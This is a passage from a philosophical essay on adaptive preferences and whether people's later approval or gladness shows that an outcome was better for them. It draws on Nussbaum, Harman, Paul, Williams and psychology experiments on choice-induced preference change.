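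Vasanti's change of mind looks like discovery, because she had learned that she could live without her husband and that women in her position had rights. A sceptic could answer that she had merely moved to new surroundings and adopted the opinions she found there. The first reading is favoured by the fact that she had lived both lives when she gave her later verdict, and that she had hated being beaten from the start, before she gained the idea that her husband had no right to do it.

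Jayamma worked at a brick kiln in Kerala, where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. At home, her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. According to Nussbaum, Jayamma neither protested nor felt wronged, because she saw this as just how things were. It had apparently never occurred to her that she might be entitled to equality, so she hadn't talked herself out of wanting it.

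Nussbaum also describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but didn't consider themselves malnourished or their village unhealthy. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their conditions, they began demanding clean water and a health visitor, so a measure based on their approval would have shown their lives getting worse.

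### Why Nussbaum wants a list

Nussbaum uses these cases against purely procedural tests of preferences. Such a test accepts any preference that a person formed in the right way, for example with full information or without intimidation, whatever its content. Elster's account is procedural, and Nussbaum thinks it gives the wrong results in both directions. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish when they learn that they can't, and they are probably better off without it. Elster's theory treats that harmless change as suspect, but it misses Jayamma's case because she hadn't given up any earlier wish.

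Requiring preferences to be informed doesn't solve the problem, because Jayamma could have known exactly what the men at the kiln earned and still have thought it natural that they earned more. A theorist could go further and count only the preferences that people would form in a community of equals, free from fear and oppressive tradition. Nussbaum replies that these conditions already contain a view about how people ought to live, and she would rather state that view openly.

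Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, freedom from assault, the use of one's imagination, friendship, play, and control over one's political and material surroundings. She argues that governments should bring everyone up to a minimum level of each, even if some people are content without it. People may still choose not to use these capabilities. Someone with enough food may fast, and a woman with the right to vote may choose not to.

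Nussbaum admits that her list goes against what many women have wanted for themselves, and that many people don't reason in the way it protects, by examining their lives critically. She still uses desire as secondary support for the list, arguing that people who have gained one of these capabilities rarely want to go back to living without it. That prediction resembles Elster's test of sending the farm labourer home, and in both cases habit could explain the result as well as learning could. A woman's refusal to give up reading would be better evidence of what reading is worth if women who had lost the ability still missed it years later.

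Nussbaum's list lets us check someone's approval against facts that don't depend on it. We can find out whether Vasanti's husband still hits her and whether Jayamma could take a better job. But the list sets minimum levels, so it is little help in ranking two lives that both meet them. Ruth would be fed, safe and free to vote whether she worked at the insurer or the school, so the list can't show which job was better for her.

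### Missing options or distorted preferences

Some critics accept that Vasanti and Jayamma were badly off but deny that anything was wrong with their preferences. The philosopher Harriet Baber argues that such women don't prefer their conditions to better ones. On her account, we judge them badly off precisely because they are not living the lives they would choose if they had other options and knew about them. A preference ranks options, including ones nobody has offered, so someone can put up with the best life available and still want a much better one.

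This fits Vasanti well. A wife who leaves a violent husband may find that her own family won't take her in, that she has no skills she can earn a living with and that the law offers her little help. Vasanti might have stayed because leaving looked worse. She left when she had somewhere to go, which suggests that she had wanted a safer life all along.

Jayamma is a harder case for Baber. She would surely have taken the men's wage if the kiln's owner had offered it, so in that sense her preferences were intact. But she didn't think she was owed it, and that belief affected what she complained about and asked for. Baber may therefore be right about her preferences while Sen and Nussbaum are right that deprivation had lowered her sense of what she was entitled to. To check both claims, an interviewer would have to ask her whether her pay was fair and whether she would take more.

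If Baber is right, people will take better options when they become available. Robeyns, in LibreTexts, describes some evidence that they don't always. The social scientist Tania Burchardt studied people born in Britain in 1970 and found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education did so. Burchardt sees this as a sign that disadvantage had shaped their aspirations. Baber could reply that staying at school wasn't an equally good option for everyone. A teenager whose family needs another wage gives up more by staying, even if a place is open to her and she would love to take it.

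Baber also argues that people who really do acquire a taste for bad conditions are usually better off if they get what they now want. This may be good advice about how to treat them, but their approval is not evidence that the conditions were good for them, just as Amy's love of tennis is not evidence that it was good for her to be forced to play by her parents.

### Bargains under constraint

The philosopher Serene Khader takes a position between Nussbaum's and Baber's. She thinks deprivation can distort preferences, but warns against treating a woman who accepts one bad thing as if her whole outlook were distorted. Such a woman may have a clear sense of her own worth and still give up one good to protect another. Khader counts a preference as adaptive only if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions bad for her flourishing, and she probably wouldn't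 have formed it in better ones. This is narrower than the broad sense, in which a preference is adaptive if it depends on what was available. Ruth's loss of interest in teaching wouldn't count for Khader, because working in insurance doesn't conflict with basic flourishing.

According to LibreTexts, Khader identifies three mistakes that outsiders make. They treat a person's lack of options as a fact about her psychology, overlook the trade-offs she is making between different goods, and fail to recognise flourishing in an unfamiliar culture or class.

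The difference between a bargain and a distorted preference shows up in how a person ranks options that she doesn't have. Take again the woman who eats last, and suppose that three arrangements are conceivable:

| Arrangement | Food | Family's support | Available to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Eats last | Secure | Yes |
| B | Equal share | At risk | Yes |
| C | Equal share | Secure | No |

If she ranks C above A, and A above B, she has made a bargain. She eats last to keep her family's support, and she would stop if she could eat equally and still keep it. If she ranks A above C, she prefers to eat last even when eating equally would not lose her that support. That may be a distorted preference, or she may have a reason that an outsider has missed, such as a religious vow. In either case she will choose A and may say that she is content with it. Her approval therefore shows that she considers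 A better than B, but we can't tell how she ranks C unless someone asks her.

Her answer about C could itself be unreliable, because people who have never seen an arrangement may be unable to imagine it. Khader recommends that development workers investigate their suspicions by talking with the people concerned. They should first find out how the preference affects those people's basic flourishing, then discuss it with them and look for a strategy for change together. These discussions let people correct an outsider's mistake, but they also let the outsider influence them, particularly if she controls the funding. Their agreement therefore isn't proof that she was right, though it would be stronger evidence if they could disagree without losing the funding.

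### Disabled people's testimony

Wrongly attributing people's contentment to adaptation can do particular harm when others already tend to disbelieve them. Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and some say that they value being disabled, but other people often explain this away as adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that this explanation assumes what it should prove. Adaptation gives us a reason to distrust someone's contentment only if she has adapted to something bad, and her testimony was supposed to help us decide whether disability is bad in itself.

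Barnes points out that the same reasoning would let us dismiss almost any minority's satisfaction. Gay people have faced severe disadvantages, and many are glad to be gay. Few people now would be persuaded that they have just adapted to their misfortune. If we reject the argument for gay people, we need an independent reason to accept it for disabled people.

Nussbaum could answer that her list supplies an independent reason, since it includes bodily health and the use of the senses. That answer would settle the matter too quickly in favor of Barnes's opponents. A deaf person who says that she lacks nothing important is disputing whether hearing belongs among the things that everyone needs, so citing the list against her only restates the disagreement. Malnutrition, however, weakens and kills people whatever they think of it, so we can establish the harm without first overruling anyone's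 view of what makes life good.

Another reply is that a preference can be set aside for two different reasons. It may be a poor guide to the person's well-being, or it may be a poor guide to what society owes her. A wheelchair user may be right that her life is going well and still be entitled to a ramp at the polling station, even if she has never wanted to vote. On this view, defenders of the capability approach can insist on the ramp without doubting her account of her life. But the reply also makes the list of capabilities less useful for judging later approval, because the lack of an entitlement no longer shows that she was wrong to be content.

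Barnes argues that an observer needs evidence that an outcome was bad before using adaptation to discount the approval of someone who has lived with it. She has not shown that disabled people never adapt, and her argument doesn't require it. Whether they rate their lives highly because they have adapted, because they know their own lives well or because they now use the scale differently is partly an empirical question, and follow-up studies of patients bear on it.

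### Is adaptation a red herring?

The philosopher Dale Dorsey goes further and calls adaptive preferences a red herring. Some of them do seem to lack authority, but he thinks adaptation is not the reason. Someone who grew up in a fishing village may love the sea because it was there, and nobody thinks her love of it matters less than a city-dweller's love of the opera. Everyone forms preferences in response to limited options, so if that alone discredited a preference, it would discredit all of them. When a preference does look suspect, Dorsey suggests looking for a different fault, such as that the person doesn't really value what she says she wants.

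Nussbaum can accept much of this. She also thinks that adaptation is often harmless, and that we need a view about which goods matter to tell when it is harmful. Elster would object, since he holds that a preference can fail to be a person's own because of how it came about, whatever its object.

Dorsey's argument concerns whether satisfying an adaptive preference benefits the person who has it. Even if adaptation is irrelevant to that question, it can still weaken a person's approval of an outcome as evidence that the outcome was better. The villager might have come to love the mountains just as much if she had grown up there, so her love of the sea doesn't show that she grew up in the better place.

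### Discounting approval needs a standard

To judge how strong the evidence from people's approval is, we have to know how often badly served people approve, which means identifying them by something other than their approval. Suppose that a health worker weighs 100 women in a village and finds that 60 are undernourished. Of these, 54 say that they eat enough, as do 38 of the other 40. The likelihood ratio for this answer, comparing adequately nourished women with undernourished women, is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the women's answers carry almost no information about whether they are undernourished.

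The health worker could work this out only because she had scales and a standard for what a woman should weigh. If she had counted women as undernourished only when they said they didn't eat enough, no undernourished woman could have approved, and approval would have looked like perfect evidence.

Discounting a person's later approval requires a standard that the person may reject. This is a minor worry for nutrition, since few people would say on reflection that being too weak to work is good for them. It is a much larger worry for items such as political participation or critical reflection, which people with serious religious or communal commitments may knowingly turn down. An outsider who discounts their approval might be correcting for resignation or overruling people who disagree with her.

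Accepting approval at face value also has a drawback, because it harms the people with the lowest hopes. The owner of Jayamma's kiln could cite her silence as proof that the women were satisfied, even though she was silent partly because of how he and others had treated women. If approval were the test, he could also pass it more cheaply by discouraging his workers than by paying them.

Nussbaum's preference for capabilities over functionings eases the dilemma when there is still a decision to make. Suppose we offer Jayamma the men's wage and a chance of promotion. If we were wrong to doubt her contentment, she can decline and carry on as before. If we leave her alone and her contentment was resignation, she may lose years of better pay. As long as the offer takes nothing away from her and she can safely refuse it, wrongly doubting her risks much less harm than wrongly believing her.

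That argument doesn't justify forcing a change on someone, and it doesn't show whether her past life was good for her. Even her response to the offer is ambiguous. If she accepts, she may have wanted promotion for years, or she may have begun to want it when she heard it was possible. If she declines, she may know that the foreman's job is miserable, or she may still believe that the job isn't for women like her.

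## Does being glad afterwards show that the outcome was better?

People who discount a deaf person's contentment usually call it adaptation, and Barnes objects that they assume what they need to prove. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, discounts it without appealing to adaptation. She argues that a person can have good reasons to be glad of an outcome even when the alternative would have been better. If so, we can establish that someone's gladness is sincere, informed and reasonable and still not know how strongly it supports the claim that the outcome was better.

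By being glad of something, Harman means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, whatever mood one is in. The inference from gladness to the better outcome then has three premises:

1. Looking back, the person prefers the outcome to the alternative.
2. Her preference is reasonable and doesn't come from misleading evidence.
3. A preference that is reasonable in this way favours the better outcome.

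If all three premises are true, the outcome was better. The second premise rules out cases where the inference obviously fails. Harman imagines a drug that leads her to make disastrous choices and keeps her delighted with them, and an expedition on which false clues convince her that she has made a great discovery. She would be glad afterwards in both cases, but nobody would consider that a reason to take the drug or go on the expedition. Her main examples satisfy the second premise, so if the inference fails in them, the problem is with the third.

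### A mother at fourteen and a deaf child

A fourteen-year-old girl is considering having a baby. She knows a child now would make it much harder to get an education and that she would be a better mother later. She also knows she would love the child and would never wish she had waited. The philosopher Derek Parfit remarked in 1984 that it can be reasonable for a teenage mother not to regret conceiving, even though things would have gone better if she had waited, and Harman agrees. Years later, the mother may admit that she would have loved a later child just as much and raised it with less difficulty. She still prefers what happened, because otherwise the child she loves would not exist.

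At fourteen she has no such child to love, so she can't use that preference as a reason to conceive. Her later gladness is reasonable because of an attachment that the decision created.

This case alone doesn't refute the third premise, since the outcome was better for the mother's actual child, which is one respect that matters to her. Harman therefore adds a case in which the same child exists either way. The parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, decide against giving him a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve. His deafness shapes his friendships, interests and character. When he is twenty, his parents love him as he is and don't wish that he had become someone so different, and he feels the same way. Harman assumes that being deaf is considerably worse than being hearing. On that assumption, the implant would have been better for Stevie and for his parents, yet it is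 reasonable for them all to be glad that he never had it.

Many deaf people reject the assumption, and so does Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*. Howard accepts that deafness closes some possibilities, but doubts that those it leaves or opens are worth less. This doubt affects Harman's claim that the parents are glad of a worse outcome, but does much less damage to her point about inference. The parents' love for the son they have would make their gladness reasonable whether deafness was much worse than hearing, slightly worse or no worse, so we can't infer from their gladness which of these is true.

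Harman rejects an argument that some deaf adults make for leaving all deaf babies untreated. They say that they are reasonably glad nobody cured them, so when they were babies, everyone should have preferred that they not be cured. Since their cases are not special, they conclude that nobody should cure any deaf baby. Harman accepts that their preference is reasonable now, but argues that this doesn't show anyone should have had it then, because deafness hasn't yet shaped a baby's character.

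### Why later preferences differ from later beliefs

Inferring that an outcome was better from being glad about it afterwards is appealing partly because a similar inference works well for beliefs. If you know that tomorrow you will reasonably believe a bridge is unsafe, and will be at least as well informed as you are now, you should believe it today. Harman states a parallel principle for preferences, which she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, you should prefer something now if you reasonably expect that you will later reasonably prefer it and be no worse placed to judge it.

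Harman thinks that the principle for beliefs may be true but the one for desires is false. Beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't depend on who is asking or when, but what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love and who we have become. For example, someone who likes her habit of challenging authority may know that serving in the Army Reserves would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and that she would then value those traits. Harman thinks that this future approval gives her no reason to enlist, but concedes that the case is less obvious than the others.

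A preference can also change without any attachment or change of character. In another example from Parfit, a patient will have either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday, she would choose Sunday. She wakes on Sunday morning, groggy and unable to remember the day before, and hopes that she had the worse operation on Saturday, because then it would be over. Some philosophers call this bias towards the future irrational. Harman replies that they rely on the same mistaken step, from what is reasonable later to what was reasonable earlier. If the bias is reasonable, then once the pain is behind them, people may reasonably prefer the outcome with more pain. To judge which outcome was better, a hedonist would have to count the pain separately, as with Ruth's early months at the insurer.

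### Being glad either way

If the girl waits and has a son, Tommy, in her twenties, she will be glad of that too, since she would never have had Tommy otherwise. So by the same reasoning, she should both conceive at fourteen and wait. Harman doesn't think this contradiction fully explains what went wrong. Someone could avoid it by concluding only that each choice is reasonable, but that would still be wrong about conceiving at fourteen.

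If a woman would be glad whichever choice she made, her gladness doesn't help us tell whether she made the better one, because she would have been glad of the worse one too. This symmetry matters more for whether her gladness is evidence than for Harman's diagnosis.

When only some people form such attachments, gladness is still weak evidence that the decision served them. Suppose that 90% of parents would be glad of their decision however it turned out, and that the other 10% are glad at the rates used for Ruth before any adaptation: 80% if the decision served them and 20% if it didn't. Then 98% of parents whose decision served them are glad, compared with 92% of those whose decision didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.07. As with adaptation, regret becomes rarer but remains just as strong as evidence, although in this case nobody has been unreasonable.

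Asking how strongly people feel doesn't solve the problem. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will be fiercely glad and unable to bear the thought of the child not existing. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad to have been sensible. A researcher who compared the strength of her gladness in the two cases would conclude that she should have the child, even though that choice is worse for the whole family.

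Howard proposes comparing whether the person would be glad or sorry under each option. She asks when we may decide for someone else, especially a child, so her test concerns what is permissible more than what is best. But the comparison also helps us judge which outcome is better.

| Decision | If it goes ahead | If it doesn't | What the attitudes favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on a paper instead of seeing a film | Glad | Sorry | Working |
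| Work on a paper instead of seeing an old friend | Glad | Glad | Neither |
| Send a bored boy to school | Sorry | Sorry | Neither |
| Give Stevie an implant | Glad | Glad | Neither |
| Break a boy's legs to make him a better clown | Glad, perhaps adaptively | Glad | Leaving his legs alone, on Howard's view |

The last row comes from a supposedly true story about an old French clown, who blessed his father for breaking his legs so that he would walk comically. Howard argues that the father should have distrusted his son's future gladness, whatever he thought of comic walking, because the injury would close off most other lives and the boy might talk himself into approving. If the father had left him alone, the boy would also have been glad, and the father would have had no such reason to distrust it. Howard's conclusion is plainly right, but the boy's attitudes do little to support it. He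 is glad either way, so the father has to consider the lost options to decide between the two outcomes. That loss would be a reason against breaking the boy's legs even if nobody had asked how he would feel later.

The comparison is more informative when the person would be glad of one option and sorry about the other. Harman still hesitates, because if attachment can make it reasonable to be glad of a worse outcome, perhaps some kind of aversion can make it reasonable to regret a better one. She considers torture but finds no clear example, so the possibility is little more than a reason for caution.

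### Wallace on what we cannot regret

R. Jay Wallace extends the effect of attachment to events further in the past. In *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), he distinguishes affirmation from "all-in regret". A person who regrets a past event in this sense prefers, on the whole, that it had gone otherwise, and is committed to changing it if they could. A person who affirms the event prefers that it had not gone otherwise. Nobody can sustain both attitudes to the same event at once, but a person can affirm an event and still see much that was bad about it.

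Wallace argues that affirming the things we love commits us to affirming whatever had to happen for them to exist. A young mother who affirms her child's existence is committed to affirming her decision to conceive, but her inability to regret the decision doesn't justify it after the fact. Wallace takes the same view of Bernard Williams's example of the painter Gauguin, who abandoned his family for his art and whose later inability to regret this supposedly justified the decision. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The View from Here* explains, Wallace thinks people can be unable to regret an action and still believe it was unjustified when they took it.

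Affirmation can also extend beyond a person's own choices. Someone devoted to an expensive pursuit may be committed to affirming the unjust social conditions that paid for it. If a man's grandparents met as refugees, neither he nor his daughter would exist without the war they fled, so on Wallace's view his love for her commits him to affirming the war. Wallace accepts conclusions of this kind and calls the result a modest form of nihilism. But the man's affirmation can't serve as evidence of whether the war was for the best, because his attitude would be the same for a small war or a catastrophic one.

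Wallace may overstate how far our attachments commit us. *Can We Intend the Past* describes his claim as being about something like a willingness to bring about whatever the loved person's existence required. That seems a lot to read into a father's love. Many people would say that they adore their children and wish the war that led to the children's birth had never happened. If they are coherent, people can regret events that produced what they love, and a lack of regret tells us a little more than Wallace's account allows.

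His separation of affirmation from justification suggests that an interviewer would do better to ask a mother who had a child at fourteen whether she would advise another fourteen-year-old to do the same, rather than whether she is glad she had the child. She can tell her own daughter to wait without wishing that her daughter had never been born. Asking about advice removes the influence of her attachment to a particular person, but not of values that the outcome gave her, which is why the old clown might well recommend broken legs.

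### Paul on experiences that change the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul studies experiences that change the preferences by which a person would judge them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's summary of her account, an experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned without it, such as how durian tastes to you. It is personally transformative if it radically alters your core preferences, values or goals. Becoming a parent may be both. The change can also be gradual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, decades of love can alter someone's preferences and projects in ways they couldn't have imagined when the relationship began.

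Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of well-treated farm animals. All your friends and relatives have already done it, and they tell you that it is the best thing ever. Their testimony is unanimous, sincere and first-hand, but they all now have a vampire's preferences. If people who had turned down the offer were just as pleased to be human, both groups would be unanimous, and you could not tell which outcome was better by counting testimonies.

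Whether the earlier or the later self should have authority is a separate question from the one about evidence, and favouring the later self wouldn't settle the choice. There are two possible later selves, a contented vampire and a contented human, and the choice determines which one will exist to judge it. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same difficulty in law and policy, where a common standard for whether a policy benefits people is whether they think it does. For life-changing experiences, this standard gives no unique answer, because people might be happy with their choice either way. Paul and Sunstein suggest that criteria of welfare might decide the matter, although it may be hard to compare such different lives on one scale.

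*Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, argues that new experiences resemble familiar ones, so we often know enough about them to estimate how desirable we would find them. This is a good answer when the choice is whether to try durian, but it helps less when the choice is whether to become a vampire. Even if you could predict exactly how much you would enjoy being a vampire, that wouldn't settle whether a vampire's enjoyment is the right measure for you to use.

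The friends' testimony is still good evidence that the change doesn't leave people miserable, and it may include facts about sleep or health that would matter to anyone.

### Williams's critical theory principle

Harman, Wallace and Paul mostly discuss approval that nobody set out to produce, while Bernard Williams was concerned with approval that comes from the power of whoever benefits from it. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), Williams states what he calls the critical theory principle: people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that same power produced the acceptance. A government can't prove its legitimacy by pointing to citizens it has drilled into believing in it. Williams thinks the principle is sound, but that it's hard to decide what counts as "produced by".

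He had worked on that problem in a chapter of an earlier book. The mere fact that someone caused a belief doesn't discredit it, since teachers cause true beliefs all day. Williams (2002), in *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, therefore asks whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. He imagines a disadvantaged group reflecting in stages on its belief that the social order is just:

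1. We believe that the order is just only because members of the more powerful group trained us to.
2. They have the authority to teach us this only if the order is just.
3. We can explain why they believe in their own authority without supposing that the order is just.

At that point, the group's acceptance no longer supports the order, because the teachers would have taught the same thing if the order had been unjust. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, identifies the fault as circularity, since people rely on a source to establish that the same source is reliable. Aytac objects that this makes the principle a poor test of domination. People who are not coerced themselves may accept a state's justification only because they share a social identity with its rulers, one formed by how the state treats outsiders. This is a problem for Williams's theory of legitimate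 government, but the principle can still be used to weigh evidence, because an approval can be worthless as evidence even if no one has been dominated.

The principle would be useless if it condemned every process that teaches people to approve of the process itself. Williams tests it on education. Many pupils are made to attend, and a good teacher replaces the compulsion with persuasion. Williams calls much successful education "a benign form of seduction". A woman who hated geography lessons and is now glad of them needn't stop being glad when she learns that her teacher won her over. The teacher had no obvious reason to teach her that the Nile flows north unless it did, and the lessons also showed her how people could find this out without the teacher.

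That protects her belief about the Nile better than it protects her approval of the lessons. Williams's test can show that she was not duped, but, as with Amy's love of tennis, it can't show that a different upbringing would have been worse. Her approval is stronger evidence that some schooling was better than none, because schooling helped her do things she had wanted to do before any teacher persuaded her, such as earn a living.

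Recovery from addiction is a harder case, because a treatment programme may set out to change how people see their past. Suppose a court sends Daniel, a heavy drinker, to a residential programme that teaches him that drink was ruining him and that the programme saved his life. Two years later, sober, he says the same. Because the programme had power over him, benefits from his praise and produced his approval, a crude application of Williams's principle would disregard his approval.

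Daniel's approval of being sober has support from outside the programme. Many heavy drinkers want to stop, and if Daniel was one of them, he favoured sobriety both before and after the programme. He can also compare the two ways of living from experience, and his doctor can check whether his liver has improved. None of this supports his claim that he owes his recovery to the programme. He has never tried another treatment or stopped on his own, and he learned to credit the programme from the people who ran it. His interview can therefore be good evidence that sobriety was better for him but poor evidence that this programme was the right way to achieve it.

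John Rawls used an apparently similar case to reject appeals to future approval altogether. A psychiatrist gives a patient shock treatment that will change her philosophical beliefs, and she later endorses both the new beliefs and the treatment. Rawls thought her endorsement was irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified. Howard replies that this dismisses her endorsement too quickly, because all our values have causes, and the patient may now have reasons for hers that she can defend independently. The two points are compatible. If the treatment simply implanted her endorsement, the endorsement shows nothing, but other people can still assess any reasons she gives, as they can with Ruth's reasons under Colburn's account.

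### When the inference does go through

Harman accepts some reasoning from later gladness. In one example, she decides to work on a paper one evening instead of going to a film because she will be glad of it the next day. She thinks this reasoning is good because working really is better for her, and that fact both makes it the right choice and will make her glad. In the teenage mother's case, however, love for her child would make her glad even if conceiving was a serious mistake.

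Harman therefore treats gladness as a reason that other facts can defeat. Her partial list of cases where this happens includes gladness that is unreasonable, comes from misleading evidence, arises from love for someone, or arises because the person can't identify with who she would otherwise have been. Howard is stricter and thinks gladness on its own never supports a choice, even when none of these applies, because someone who is glad she finished the paper might have been just as glad if she had seen an old friend instead. Howard is right that we need to know something about the alternative. But where people tend to regret their worse choices, Harman can fairly treat gladness as evidence without checking the alternative every time.

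Inferring from a person's gladness that the outcome was better is safest when she judges by concerns that she had before the choice and would have kept under either option. Harman gives the example of someone choosing between a lucrative job with eighty-hour weeks and a modest one that leaves time for her family. She already loves her family, and she would still love them if she took the lucrative job. If she picks the modest job and is glad of the evenings at home, she is judging it by a concern that the job didn't create. The inference also requires that she have a fair idea of what the other job would have been like, and that she would have admitted it if the modest job had disappointed her.

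Ruth might say that the job at the insurer was right because she can visit her mother on weekday evenings, which she had always wanted to do, whereas the school's timetable would have kept her late. That is evidence that the insurer was better for her in a way she cared about all along, and anyone can check the timetable. She might instead say that the job was right because she met her closest friend there and can't bear to think of never having known him. That may be an excellent reason to be glad, but she would probably have made friends at the school too, and she would now be saying the same about one of them.

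## Experiments on liking what one is given

Nobody can rerun Ruth's year with the school in place of the insurer, but psychologists can run similar tests with smaller outcomes, such as posters and photographs. They decide at random how a person gets something, or whether she can give it back, and then ask how much she likes it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start. If one group later likes its outcomes more, psychologists can attribute the difference to how people got them or whether they could give them back.

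### The free-choice experiment

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate a set of items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate the items again. Ratings of the chosen item rose and ratings of the rejected one fell. The usual explanation is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. People feel uncomfortable that the rejected item has good points and the chosen one has bad points, and they ease the discomfort by changing how they value the two. Daryl Bem proposed instead that people infer what they like partly from what they choose, much as they would infer a stranger's tastes.

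Many later experiments gave the same result. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, cite a meta-analysis of 18 studies that put the average effect at 0.61 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.)

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that the same pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. They assume only that ratings and choices both roughly follow what people like, and that ratings contain some random error. A person may then give two items the same rating even though she likes one more. She will tend to choose that one, and her second ratings will tend to show the difference that her first ratings missed.

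Suppose Ruth rates posters out of 10, and each rating is a point too high or a point too low, at random. Of the posters she rates 7, half are really worth 6 to her and half are worth 8. She chooses between two posters she rated 7. She takes the better one if they differ and tosses a coin if they don't.

| True worth of the two posters | Share of pairs | Chosen poster's average second rating | Rejected poster's average second rating |
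|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 25% | 8 | 8 |
| 8 and 6 | 50% | 8 | 6 |
| 6 and 6 | 25% | 6 | 6 |
| All pairs | 100% | 7.5 | 6.5 |

The chosen poster seems to have gained half a point and the rejected one to have lost half a point, although Ruth's tastes haven't changed.

The same mistake can affect experiments that collect no ratings after the choice. In 2007 Egan, Santos and Bloom found three stickers that each four-year-old seemed to like equally, let the child choose between two of them, and then offered the rejected sticker against the third. Only 37% of the children took the rejected sticker, and the researchers compared this with the 50% they expected if rejecting a sticker had no effect. But suppose a child chose sticker A over sticker B, and C is the third sticker. If the child's choices follow a fixed order of preference, that order must be ABC, ACB or CAB, and B comes before C in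 only one of the three. Chen and Risen conclude that about a third of the children should take B even if their preferences never change, which is close to the 37% observed.

To find out how much of the usual effect this artefact explains, Chen and Risen changed the order of the tasks. Eighty students ranked fifteen art prints and later ranked them again. Half chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth before the second ranking, as in Brehm's method, and the other half chose after it. In the first group, the chosen print moved 2.20 places relative to the rejected one. In the second group, the print that students would later choose moved 1.75 places, even though they didn't yet know they would be choosing. The difference between the groups could easily have arisen by chance.

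In a second experiment, researchers made the choice matter more by promising each of 100 students the print they chose. The figures were 1.94 and 0.94 places, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Choosing may have changed some preferences, but Brehm's method would have attributed the whole 1.94 places to it.

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the theorem is false as stated, though a version of it holds in a particular case. The students who chose last displayed the artefact, so it doesn't depend on the proof. Izuma and Murayama also reproduced it in a computer simulation of people whose preferences never changed. The simulated effect was larger after hard choices than after easy ones, a pattern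 that psychologists had taken as support for dissonance theory.

### Blind choices and paid choices

One way round the problem is to have people make choices that can't reflect their tastes. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked 21 people to rate from 1 to 6 how happy they would be to holiday in each of 80 destinations. The experimenters then told them that two destinations would flash up too briefly to see, and asked them to choose the left or the right one, but only strings of symbols appeared. After each choice, the screen showed two destinations, with a star above the one the participant had supposedly picked.

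Ratings of the "chosen" destinations rose by only about a tenth of a point, but the rise was fairly consistent across people, at roughly half a standard deviation of their individual changes. Ratings of the "rejected" destinations stayed the same. In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 people, a computer openly made the choice, and neither set of ratings changed detectably.

People who were given a holiday apparently came to like it more only if they thought they had picked it. If this holds for larger decisions, steering someone towards an outcome will produce more approval than assigning it to her. If an agency had placed Ruth with the insurer, she would have had no decision of her own to justify. But her assistant left the last step to her, so she could come to like the job partly because she believed she had chosen it on its merits.

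A study of 60 people and imaginary holidays is thin support for that conclusion. Izuma and Murayama note that the difference between the blind choices and the computer's choices is significant only on a lenient, one-sided test. When they combined this study with three others that had dealt with the artefact, the average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, less than half the earlier estimate. A larger meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, covered 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. They estimated the effect at 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and found no sign that selective publication explained it. Choosing something does seem to make people like it more, though by less than psychologists believed for fifty years.

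The effect may depend on options being vague enough to reinterpret. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, looked for the effect in choices between lotteries that paid real money. One target lottery paid £4.70 with 32% probability and £1.50 otherwise. Participants first chose between the target and another lottery, which was randomly assigned to be either plainly worse, so that they would take the target, or plainly better, so that they would reject it. They then chose between the target and a new lottery, such as one that paid £3.70 with 38% probability and £1.70 otherwise.

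Each person made eight of these second choices. People who had earlier chosen the targets took them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for people who had earlier rejected them. With 586 people in the analysis, the experiment had a good chance of detecting even a small effect.

This doesn't refute the other studies, because the first choice was too easy to cause any discomfort, and it is hard to find new appeal in a 32% chance of £4.70. It is easier to find it in a holiday in Greece. Jobs have features of both kinds. Ruth can't persuade herself that her salary is higher than it is, but she has plenty of room to decide that office life suits her.

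### Photographs that can't go back

In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) tested whether people like an outcome more when they can't undo it. They taught Harvard students to take and print photographs that meant something to them. Each student made two prints and gave one up. The experimenters told some students they could swap the prints during the next few days, and told others the choice was final. Students rated how much they preferred one print to the other on a 17-point scale, before giving one up and again about three days later.

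Preference for the kept print grew about one standard deviation more among students who couldn't swap than among those who could. This is a large effect, but it comes from only 25 students. A similar difference remained about eleven days after the choice, when nobody could swap any longer, but it was only marginally significant. A separate group of 30 students predicted that the chance to swap would make no difference to their feelings.

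Gilbert and Ebert left out the one student who asked to swap. That probably made the students who could swap look happier with their prints than they were, so it can't explain the result. A more serious problem is that students already knew, when they chose, whether they could swap later. Those facing a final choice may have chosen more carefully, in which case they would have liked their prints more because they had made a better decision.

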